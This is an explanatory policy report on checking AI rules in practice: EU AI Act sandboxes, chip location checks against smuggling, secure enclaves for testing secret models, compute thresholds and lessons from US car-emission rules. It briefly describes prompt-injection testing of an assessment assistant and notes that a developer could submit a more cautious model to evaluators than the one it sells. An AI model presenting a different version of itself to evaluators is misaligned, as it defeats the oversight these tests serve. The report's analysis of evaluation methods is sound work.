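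The testers ran two tests. They wrote one themselves to measure how well the assistant completed assessments with different underlying models and in different languages. For the other, they used StrongReject, an existing benchmark, to measure resistance to prompt injection, in which someone enters text that makes a model disregard its instructions. Buscemi and colleagues report that a "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks succeeded. The start-up added safeguards, and the assistant did better when retested on StrongReject. Legal experts then judged the remaining risk, and EUSAIR attached the test report to its exit report.

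The start-up fixed the weakness before selling the product, which is the purpose of a sandbox. The evidence for the size of the improvement is limited. Buscemi and colleagues give no attack success rates for either run, so their description would fit a drop from 40% to either 35% or 2%. The developers also added the safeguards after seeing the first results, so a second run of the same benchmark can overstate how well the assistant would resist new attacks.

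StrongReject measures whether a model can be tricked into giving useful answers to harmful questions, on subjects such as violence and crime. The more likely attack on this product is that a customer, or a document the customer pastes in, might get the assistant to describe a risky use of health data as harmless. An assistant that refuses every question about weapons could still do this. The testers' own test was closer to the product's purpose, but it measured performance rather than resistance to manipulation.

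### The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator

The pilot also tried out the testers' own software, the AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator, which is an open-source framework for the technical part of a sandbox. Buscemi and colleagues drew up 11 requirements for such software based on Articles 57 and 58, talks with authorities and EU initiatives, and their experience as testers.

| Requirement | Why a sandbox needs it |
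|---|---|
| 1. Adjustable tests | A hiring tool and a medical device need different measures and thresholds |
| 2. Room for outside tools | No single tool covers everything an authority may ask about |
| 3. Separate views of the results | Lawyers, engineers and officials need different information |
| 4. Open-source core | Officials must be able to inspect the software that produces the evidence |
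| 5. Plug-ins | Specialists can add tests for their sector without changing the core |
| 6. Use on any premises | Hospitals and banks may be unable to let their data leave |
| 7. Access by role | The company and the authority each have information the other may not see |
| 8. Automatic reports | One set of results has to serve the company, the authority and the public |
| 9. Tamper-evident log | The authority must be able to check that nobody altered the results |
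| 10. Shared data model | Results from different tools must be comparable |
| 11. Security | The software holds sensitive details of products under scrutiny |

Most of these concern how evidence is handled. COMPL-AI uses the same tests for every language model, whereas the Configurator lets each project choose its tests and standardises how the results are handled.

The shared data model does most of this work. Testing tools report their findings in incompatible ways. One might return 0.67, where a higher number is better, another might list 24 successful attacks out of 200, and a checklist might contain only "yes" or "no". The Configurator stores each result in the same form, with the information someone needs to interpret it. With an invented result, a simplified entry would look like this:

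```
System:   impact-assessment assistant, version 2
Test:     StrongReject, with its settings and dataset
Measure:  share of attacks that succeeded, 0 to 1, lower is better
Result:   0.12
Duty:     Article 15, cybersecurity
```

Once every result has this form, the same dashboard and report can display them all, and an authority could in principle compare projects. Buscemi and colleagues have fitted ten sets of tests to the model, covering language models and older kinds of machine learning, but have not yet tried it on more specialised fields. Comparisons would also have limits, because two products can both score 0.12 on attacks when a successful attack makes one produce a rude sentence and the other a false medical record.

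The data model, the dashboard and the report generator all worked in the pilot without changes. The pilot did not use the questionnaire that profiles a product at the start or the component that runs the tests. The testers ran both tests elsewhere and imported the results. The pilot also produced no tamper-evident log, so the Configurator would not have revealed any change made to a result between the test and the report. An authority that relies on a company's test results needs assurance that they were not altered, though nobody suggests that they were in this case.

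Buscemi and colleagues compared the Configurator with six other tools and frameworks, including AI Verify and COMPL-AI, and found that only the Configurator addressed all 11 requirements at least in part. This is unsurprising, since they wrote the requirements and built the software to meet them. They rate the Configurator as fully meeting eight requirements, but acknowledge that the pilot did not test five of those eight.

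### Who chooses the tests

In the sandbox projects Buscemi and colleagues envisage, the technical tester selects the tests in consultation with the provider, who knows the system best. The authority can insist on a minimum set, but a provider that steers the selection can still make its product look good without falsifying anything.

Suppose the firm with the CV tool agrees to tests of accuracy, robustness and security, the tool passes all three, and nobody proposes a test for bias. The resulting report would be accurate, but a recruiter who read it would probably conclude that the tool is safe to use. The employers in New York who chose which data their bias auditors saw had a similar advantage.

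The Configurator records which tests the parties selected and prints the list in the report, so that an authority can see what they left out. Buscemi and colleagues accept that this reduces the conflict of interest without removing it. The list is also useful only if the reader knows which tests should be on it. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026), from the same Luxembourg institute, reports that national authorities have limited or no technical expertise in assessing AI, depending on the country, and that companies often do not know which test suits their product or how to interpret the result. The institute bases these observations on its own work with partners, which gives it a reason to see demand for outside testers, but they agree with Open Loop's warning about understaffed regulators.

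Testing can miss a risk because of an error in the product's profile, which is written before anyone selects a test. In the current release, a language model writes the profile from the company's answers to a questionnaire. During internal use, it sometimes put a product in the wrong sector or left out people the product affects. If the CV tool's profile mentions recruiters but not applicants, nothing in it prompts the people choosing tests to consider bias. Users can correct the profile by hand, and Buscemi and colleagues plan to measure how consistent the profiles are.

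An authority could avoid much of this by publishing a minimum set of tests for each type of product before providers apply. Providers could add tests but not drop any. Buscemi and colleagues leave open who should make the final decision. They also ask which body could confirm that a test measures what an article of the Act requires, a task not currently assigned to any body.

### Clarifying the law and testing the product

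The Bundesnetzagentur sees AI Act sandboxes mainly as a way to resolve legal questions that also concern other companies, and states that they are "not primarily about technical feasibility checks". EUSAIR calls a sandbox that adds structured technical testing a "digital sandbox", a term with no legal status of its own. The trials so far fall at different points between these two models.

| Trial | Work on the law | Tests of the product | Published or delivered |
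|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Training and advice on the Act's duties | A compliance check in the last phase | 16 guides |
| Germany | The overlap of three laws | None | Two exit reports; a document on medical AI |
| EUSAIR pilot | Experts' view of the remaining risk | Two tests, one of them repeated after a fix | An exit report with the test results attached |

In *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe a technical platform they built in Finland, where companies and universities can try out AI models with controlled access and a record of who approved what. They distinguish this technical sandboxing from regulatory sandboxing. A firm that tested there would not get an exit report, because the platform has no regulator and only a competent authority can set up a sandbox under the Act.

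Legal advice and testing give different information about whether a rule can be implemented. The makers of the invented skin-cancer software could learn from officials that the rule requires images representative of the patients they expect. Only a test can show whether they can meet that requirement, for example by revealing that the software misses twice as many tumours on dark skin. Even after testing, someone has to decide whether the measured accuracy is "appropriate".

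Authorities have a practical reason to favour legal advice over technical testing. Landa-Oregi and colleagues describe the technical set-up as slow, complex and different for every product, whereas an experienced official can discuss a classification question in an afternoon. A small authority could advise many companies with the resources it would need to test a few. If most sandboxes focus on legal advice, they will uncover unclear wording and conflicts between laws, as the German one did, but will rarely show that a requirement is technically infeasible.

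Sandboxes of both kinds have so far concentrated on the provider. Article 58 allows a provider to apply together with a deployer, so a firm with a CV tool could apply with a retail chain that uses it. The authority could then run an end-to-end test, following a job application from the tool to the recruiter to the rejected applicant. Buscemi and colleagues mention no customer of the start-up among the participants in their pilot.

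### One working sandbox and the fear of lax ones

According to The Regulatory Review, only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox in May 2026, when the legislators agreed to postpone the deadline by a year. An August 2025 count that Marcelin cites also found one, in Spain. At that time, five more countries were setting theirs up, four had announced plans and 16 had not communicated any. In May 2025, the Future of Life Institute had also described Denmark's sandbox as operational, so the total depends partly on what counts as a sandbox under the Act.

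The only working sandbox finished its first round in June 2026. AESIA intends to open new calls under a bill that the Spanish government approved on 26 May. The EUSAIR pilots were also due to end in June, so few companies may have been testing products under supervision in the second half of the year.

Marcelin warns that companies might choose the least strict sandbox once several exist. The rules allow this because the Commission's draft does not require companies to apply in their home country, and Article 58 gives participation the same legal effect throughout the EU. Countries will differ in staff, money and ambition. A firm whose national authority insists on a bias test could instead apply to a country that offers a legal consultation and a quick exit report, then show that report to inspectors everywhere.

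A company would gain little by choosing a lenient authority. Inspectors must take the exit report positively into account, but they can see which duties it covered and don't have to accept the product. A strict authority's report may also carry more weight with a hospital or an investor. The greater danger is probably that authorities may compete for start-ups by asking less of them. The Commission's draft provides for common templates for plans and reports, which would make weak projects easier to spot. But the draft sets no minimum amount of testing, and an exit report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree.

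The member states have since sought more consistency among sandboxes in general, agreeing on common principles in a recommendation on 4 December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). For AI, the fear of lax sandboxes remains a prediction, because companies have so far had almost no choice between sandboxes.

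## Prototypes for checking rules on chips and frontier models

Companies apply to join regulatory sandboxes and want the regulator to understand their products. Lawmakers have also proposed rules for parties who may prefer to hide the facts, such as chip smugglers and AI developers with trade secrets. These rules depend on measurements that nobody took routinely when the rules were first proposed, so engineers had to work out how to take them.

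### Locating a chip by its reply time

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but buyers in third countries can ship the chips there. Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers, but smugglers can stage what the inspectors see. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the alleged scheme, which included dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers and a defendant posing as an assistant from a local law firm.

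Measuring signal delay is a way to check a chip's location without visiting it. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay.

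If the server is in Singapore, a reply from the nearest sizeable Chinese cities, about 2,000 km away, would take at least 20 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out China, but it doesn't show whether the reply came from Singapore or Malaysia. If the server is in Hanoi, the Chinese border is only about 150 km away, so a reply would have to arrive within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China.

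The server also has to know which chip replied. Each advanced AI chip holds a unique cryptographic key. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is new each time. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign adds 100 km to its possible distance from the server. Measurements from several servers narrow the area where the chip could be, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains.

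Smugglers could still interfere. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a fast private line can make a distant chip seem close. If the verifier assumes that messages travel 100 km per millisecond, as they might on ordinary internet routes, a private line at twice that speed halves the apparent distance. Assuming the full speed of light in fibre avoids this error but leaves a larger area to search. Someone who controls the server can also report any delay they like, and someone who copies a chip's key can answer from a computer in Singapore.

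### Nvidia's software

Engineers have built a rudimentary version of the check for Nvidia's H100 chip, and it worked. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a full system would take about a year and cost under $1 million for the chip's software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) had estimated two to four years and described the method as relatively imprecise.

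Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software for monitoring chips across data centres, in December 2025. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require cloud firms outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use the tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Fleet Intelligence estimates where chips are by combining communication delays with data that the servers report about themselves (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, and a Georgetown University research centre says the location estimates are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds*, 2026).

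The 100,000 chips are weak evidence about smuggling, because the software has so far been optional and a customer with something to hide could choose not to install it. Chips in a warehouse or shipping container also cannot respond to checks, so a smuggler can divert them before the first one. The rule would have to specify what happens when a chip stops responding. In one study of 1,056 chips that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the data centre replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, 450 of 100,000 chips would disappear each year without any smuggling, before counting network failures.

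Avellar and Grunewald would use a suspicious result to trigger an inspection. They also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which would be hard for anyone whose chips are in another country.

### A bill that depends on what is feasible

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2025, would make location checks a condition of export. Under an August 2025 text of the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), the Commerce Secretary would have a year to require a mechanism based on technology that is "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Whether a mechanism met that test would therefore depend partly on how developed the prototypes were on that date.

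Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether the tracking requirements are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account more credible, although the company had earlier declined to say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

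The bill might not require the new technology. A July 2025 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also have accepted on-site audits and certifications by US-headquartered companies. That would give the government an alternative if signal checks work poorly, but the alternative includes the kind of inspection that the Super Micro defendants allegedly staged.

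The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after the indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The bill has not become law, and in mid-November it was still one of three chip bills senators were considering for the annual defence act.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Even a perfect location check gives no information about the models people train on the chips. To test a model, an outside evaluator has to run questions on it, but the evaluator has reason to keep the questions private and the developer has reason to keep the model's weights private. A developer who sees the questions may train on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.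 The weights are the developer's most valuable property, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

A secure enclave, like the one GDPRuler runs in, is a protected environment that even the computer's owner cannot access. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a key it creates at the start and destroys at the end. It also hashes the software inside and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, producing a statement called an attestation. Before sending anything, the evaluator and the developer each check that the hash matches the program they approved. The evaluator then sends the questions, the developer sends the weights, and the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

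A genuine enclave would still leak secrets if the program inside it were written to do so, so both sides need to read the code first. But the developer's code for running the model may also be secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out some lines if software confirms that the hidden lines use only functions from an approved list. The list would include adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection.

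### Three trials of outside access

The first trial was simpler and used no enclave. The Christchurch Call is a coalition of governments and technology companies that formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. It wanted outside researchers to study recommendation algorithms without seeing users' data. In 2023 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, installed its system at LinkedIn and the video platform Dailymotion. Four researchers wrote their programs using invented data and sent them to the platforms, which ran them on real records and returned the results.

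LinkedIn's records covered about 70 million sessions and included the top post in the user's feed for each one (OpenDP). The system protected users with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the answers so that no single person's record can noticeably change them. LinkedIn set the limit on how much the answers could reveal in total.

On Dailymotion, the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations, while LinkedIn spread attention more evenly, according to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*. Outsiders could hardly have learned this without the analyses OpenMined describes, but those dealt with job postings and suggestive videos, not terrorist content. The companies could also refuse any question, as Beers and Toner (2025) point out in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*.

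In 2024 OpenMined tested a secure enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement, though neither had secret material to protect.

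In August 2026, Google DeepMind supplied real secrets for a test in which two groups evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI, an auditing institute, used reserved prompts that no model had processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own unpublished prompts about harmful content.

| Trial | What the outsiders brought | What was secret | Scale | What they still had to trust |
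|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch Call, 2023 | Programs to run on the platforms' data | User and business data | Two platforms, four researchers | That the platforms had loaded complete, genuine data |
| Anthropic and the UK institute, 2024 | Biology questions | Nothing | GPT-2, five rows | Attestation services run by Microsoft and Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Unpublished prompts | Prompts and weights | One small model, one AI chip | Some of Google's code, and Google's attestation service |

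The last entry in the table is a serious limit, because the evaluators could not inspect all the code. Gemini relied on Google's proprietary code, and rewriting it to use only open-source functions would have been too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The usual case for an enclave also depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not conspiring against the user. In this trial, Google was both the cloud company and the developer under test, and its own service signed and verified the attestation. Nobody suggests that Google cheated, but the trial does not show that an evaluator could have detected cheating.

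Model size is another obstacle. The chip had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 such chips for its weights alone, and the connections between them would need protection too. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now the time people need for legal agreements and code review.

An enclave also cannot show by itself that the model inside is the one customers will use. A developer could submit a more cautious version and sell another. Beers and Toner mention a check against such swaps as a feature for future systems.

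### Counting the operations

A law that requires tests has to define which models need them. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

For a language model, a common estimate is:

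operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula counts only the parameters used. If this model used 50 billion per token, the estimate would be 2.4 × 10^24.

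The developer can check the figure against its hardware. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in training. At that rate, ten thousand of them would take 28 days to train the model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a provider may use either method if it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, the true figure for this model could be as high as 1.25 × 10^25.

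Suppose an earlier model of the same size generated 1.5 trillion of the 8 trillion training tokens. This takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 6 × 10^23 in all, which brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25. The guidelines follow the Act's preamble, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, so generating the data puts the developer over the threshold.

In distillation, a small model trains on the output of a large one. Suppose a new model with 30 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens generated by the 200-billion-parameter model.

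| What the developer counts | Total operations | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The small model's own training | 1.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Also the writing of its training text | 5.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Also the large model's original training, at 9.6 × 10^24 | 1.54 × 10^25 | Yes |

The large model's output is synthetic data, so the second row follows from the same principle. The third row is harder to justify, because the preamble's list does not mention the training of another model. Leaving out the operations used to train the large model lets a small model gain much of the large one's ability without its operation count. But including them would require developers to know a number that their supplier may keep secret.

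Under the guidelines, a model that its original provider keeps training after release is still the same model, so the added computation counts toward its total. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the 200-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 3.2 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it on 30 billion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^22 operations, about 1% of the threshold.

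If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25 if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 if it is not. The fine-tuning used more than the second limit, 3.3 × 10^22. The same work would therefore make the company a provider if the original developer kept its figure secret, but only a user if the developer published it.

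These definitions make the threshold usable, but an outsider cannot work out the total from a finished model. The Commission must rely on the provider's records, perhaps compared with electricity bills and cloud invoices. The total is also only a rough guide to danger. Because training methods improve, a model just under the threshold in 2026 is probably more capable than one just over it in 2024. Under the Act, the Commission can designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, and providers can argue that a larger model does not. Judging either case requires evidence about what the model can do.

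### What the US frontier bills assume

Three proposals in the US Congress would go further and let the government block dangerous models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of frontier models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

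All three depend on officials having access to a model and on their tests being able to identify a dangerous one. Access now often requires the developer's consent. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK's institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so the developers it covers would no longer have that choice.

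The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could test a model without anyone moving its weights. They would still need some assurance that the company was not recording their questions. An enclave could provide that assurance if the company did not also control the attestation. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. The enclave trials took 21 months to get from GPT-2 and five public questions to a small commercial model on a single AI chip.

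## What a successful or failed trial proves

Google DeepMind's enclave test worked, but only on one small model and with code that the evaluators could not fully inspect. Supporters of mandatory outside testing could cite it as proof that such testing is feasible, and opponents could cite it as proof that it is not. Either argument would need further premises to get from a prototype to a rule.

### From a failed prototype to an unworkable rule

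Anyone who concludes from a failed trial that the rule cannot work is assuming that:

1. the builders read the rule as the authority would;
2. they tried as hard as people facing fines;
3. the fault lay in the rule, and not in old systems or missing data.

Builders often read a rule more strictly than an authority would, to be safe or to find the worst case. For example, the largest slowdown of Redis came from a strict reading of the GDPR.

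The US Clean Air Act of 1970, which limited emissions from new cars, also left room for interpretation. A carmaker might have been able to meet the limits with its family cars but not its sports cars. According to Leventhal (1973), in the appeal court's judgment on the limits, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looked at the industry as a whole. Companies could not claim that the technology was unavailable as long as "basic demand" for new cars could be met, even if buyers had fewer kinds to choose from. Under that reading, a company's failure to clean up its sports car would not have shown a fault in the law.

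Builders can ask the authority to confirm their reading of a rule before they start. If it refuses, they can build for two readings, one strict and one loose. If the prototype fails only under the strict one, the result supports clarifying the wording but is weak grounds for dropping the duty.

### Limits that no production car met

Volunteers can give up when a task becomes difficult. Open Loop's participants lost nothing if they called a duty unrealistic too soon, whereas a company facing a fine might have kept looking for a solution. The Clean Air Act gives some idea of how much difference the threat of a fine makes.

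The Act was a technology-forcing law. *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (National Research Council, 2006) defines technology forcing as setting a limit and a deadline that companies can meet only with technology that has worked in an experiment or pilot but is not yet in widespread commercial use. Even a technology-forcing law therefore starts from a prototype, though perhaps a crude one. For cars, the prototype was the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that burns off pollutants. The engineer Eugene Houdry had built a basic version by the late 1950s.

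Congress required 1975 models to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than 1970 models, and required a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Ford told Congress that existing technology would not let it "continue to produce cars after January 1, 1975", as the law professor Ann Carlson recounts in Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026). Senator Cooper, whose committee drafted the limits, argued the opposite, saying in an interview reprinted in the Congressional Record that without fixed standards "you won't get the maximum effort".

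Congress let the EPA suspend the limits for one year, but only if a company showed that the technology was unavailable and the agency found that "all good faith efforts" had been made. A company that had not made those efforts could not get a suspension by pointing to a failed prototype.

Five companies applied in spring 1972. The EPA had results from 500 test cars. One met the limits, and none had driven the 50,000 miles over which a car had to keep meeting them. The EPA refused the applications because it expected engineers to improve the devices before production began. In February 1973 the appeal court told the agency to reconsider because it had not shown that its prediction method was reliable.

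By then the cars were better. Six General Motors (GM) cars had completed 50,000 miles. Three met the limits at the end, and two came close. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, set out his new decision that April (reprinted in Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension*, 1973). He estimated that models making up at least 66% of sales would pass, which he considered too few. He granted the extra year but set interim limits, which were stricter in California so that every manufacturer would have to start using catalysts there.

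| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Interim limits for 1975, most of the country | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limits for 1975 and 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Limits in force by 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Congress postponed the original limits again in 1974 and 1977. According to the EPA's timeline, *Milestones*, new cars first met the amended standards in 1981, after Congress had loosened the nitrogen oxide limit. Critics cite this record against technology-forcing. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* lists unmet standards, postponed deadlines and enforcement delayed by court disputes.

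It was right to conclude from the 1972 tests that carmakers could not meet the limits by 1975, but wrong to conclude that they could never meet the limits for two of the three pollutants. Even the interim limits for those two were 83% below the emissions of an uncontrolled car.

A deadline produces this effort only if companies believe it will hold. In 1970 the US road safety agency ordered the same carmakers to protect front-seat passengers automatically by July 1973, which in practice meant airbags. GM had working airbags and fitted them to 1,000 Chevrolets for field testing. It then sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976 and stopped offering the airbags. They came back about 15 years after their introduction, mainly because buyers had become willing to pay for safety.

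Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, attribute much of the difference between the emission and airbag cases to how the agencies implemented the rules. The safety agency could postpone its own deadline, while the EPA could grant only a one-year extension, and anything longer needed an Act of Congress. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, think this explanation neglects how complex each technology was. They counted patents from 1968 to 1998 and found that filings for both emission control and safety rose in the 1970s and 1990s, when regulation was strict, and fell in between. Safety patents rose even though the airbag rule had failed, so a rise in invention is weak evidence that a rule is working.

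More effort helps with only some failures. The test cars missed a numerical target, but the gap was closing. More engineering would not settle which of three true explanations the retail chain should put in its rejection letter. A trial should therefore record how fast results improve. If a method for explaining rejections names the right factor 70% of the time in the first month and 82% in the third, a later deadline may be enough. If it stays at 70% while several teams work on it, the drafter should probably change the duty.

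### When a wrong guess is expensive

Regulators often have to act before they know which kind of failure they are looking at. At the 1972 hearings, an EPA official, George Allen, argued that the agency should keep the limits when in doubt. He reasoned that it could still relax them if nobody could comply, but could hardly reinstate them if it suspended them and the technology turned out to exist.

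Leventhal replied that relaxing the limits late would also hurt companies that had prepared to meet them. Ford seemed to be ahead of GM, and cars with stronger emission controls drove worse. If the EPA relaxed the limits just before production because GM could not meet them, Ford would be left with cars that drove worse because of controls the law no longer required. The court judged that wrongly refusing a suspension would do more damage than wrongly granting one, partly because a year's delay would add little pollution.

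If a regulator relaxes a rule after every failed trial, companies learn to wait rather than prepare. The EU's 2026 postponement of the high-risk rules probably had a milder version of this effect on companies that had prepared for the original date.

### Leaded petrol and overheated catalysts

A prototype can also fail because of the conditions it has to work in. Houdry's catalytic converter would have failed any trial on the leaded petrol that almost all cars then used, because lead coats the catalyst and stops it working. The remedy was to change the fuel. Carmakers could not have arranged this themselves, but the EPA required petrol stations to sell unleaded petrol.

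Some reported catalyst failures resulted from how the companies ran their tests and what they counted as a failure. Chrysler reported failure rates of up to 40%. Ruckelshaus found that Chrysler's test cycles overstressed engine parts, which had previously broken about ten times as often on such cycles as on the road. The companies had also tended to count any physical damage as a failure. When EPA staff compared five melted or cracked catalysts from Ford's tests with 14 undamaged ones, they found no statistically significant difference in how well they worked.

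A company's records can also be the obstacle. A hospital that keeps patient data in 30 databases without a common patient number cannot find everything it holds about one person. If its prototype for handling erasure requests fails, the builders can repeat the trial on a new database filled with invented patients. If the second trial succeeds, the duty to erase data is feasible and the old records are the problem.

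The hospital has to comply using its existing databases, which is a case for giving it a longer transition or public money. If a drafter instead concluded that nobody can erase patient data, the resulting exemption would also cover new hospitals.

### From a successful prototype to a workable rule

A successful trial proves that a rule is workable only if:

1. the participants resemble the people the rule will bind;
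2. the result holds at scale and under attack;
3. every actor in the chain has a reason to cooperate.

Ruckelshaus estimated the share of each company's 1975 sales that he was confident would pass, and his estimates show how much the choice of participants matters.

| Company | Share of sales |
|---|---|
| GM | 93% |
| Ford | 55% |
| American Motors and International Harvester | 26% each |
| Chrysler | 0% |

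A trial with GM alone would have suggested that the limits were ready to take effect, while a trial with Chrysler alone would have suggested that they were hopeless. Companies that volunteer for AI trials are likely to have already made some progress. A small sample can mislead even if it is random. If 26% of all companies could not comply, ten chosen at random would still all succeed about one time in 20.

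Mass production can bring problems that a prototype doesn't reveal. In 1972 the EPA raised its emission estimates to allow for "prototype-to-production slippage", since a hand-built car might have features that a factory could not reproduce. In 1973 the concern was that the industry would have to make about ten million catalysts a year with almost no experience of mass-producing them. GM said that serious unforeseen problems were "very probable". Ruckelshaus therefore chose California, with about 10% of national sales, as a larger trial before the full one.

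The fear turned out to be exaggerated. According to the National Research Council, about 81% of new cars in the 1975 model year had the first type of catalyst, although the EPA had expected that most models outside California would not need one. This widespread use is weaker evidence about the original limits, which would have required the same catalysts to perform better.

Attackers seldom try to defeat a trial, because they gain nothing by it. The attacker may also be the company being tested. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running, which let the cars pass every time. Organisers can look for this kind of cheating by hiring people to do what Horshack did, unasked, with the Nikon camera.

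The easiest assumption to overlook is that everyone along the chain will cooperate, because a trial includes only people who agreed to take part. Emission controls made cars from 1968 to 1974 drive worse and use more fuel, and some owners tampered with the controls. Later, a driver who filled up with leaded petrol could ruin a catalyst without noticing any difference, and the manufacturer was not liable if it had told buyers to use unleaded. The generators in Indicator's audits had the same problem with platforms, which lost nothing by ignoring the generators' marks.

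Before relying on a successful trial, a drafter can list everyone whose help the result depended on and ask what each would lose by refusing. For the rejection letters, the software firm would have to disclose part of its scoring method and would gain nothing. A trial with a friendly firm doesn't show whether other firms would disclose theirs.

### Feasibility as a veto

In the 1950s a Los Angeles County official, Kenneth Hahn, wanted to require emission controls on new cars. The county's lawyers told him this would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until a satisfactory device was on the market. Carmakers could therefore avoid the rule by not producing one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls, and the case was settled.

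Critics of industry-run trials fear that if lawmakers will not impose a duty until a trial has succeeded, the companies that would bear the duty will decide whether it exists. A company could choose a strict reading of the rule, assign two people to the work and truthfully report that it failed.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is particularly exposed to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate its regulator, because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) adds that when rules are too vague, authorities will very likely defer to standards that industry offers. A company that runs a trial is well placed to supply those standards.

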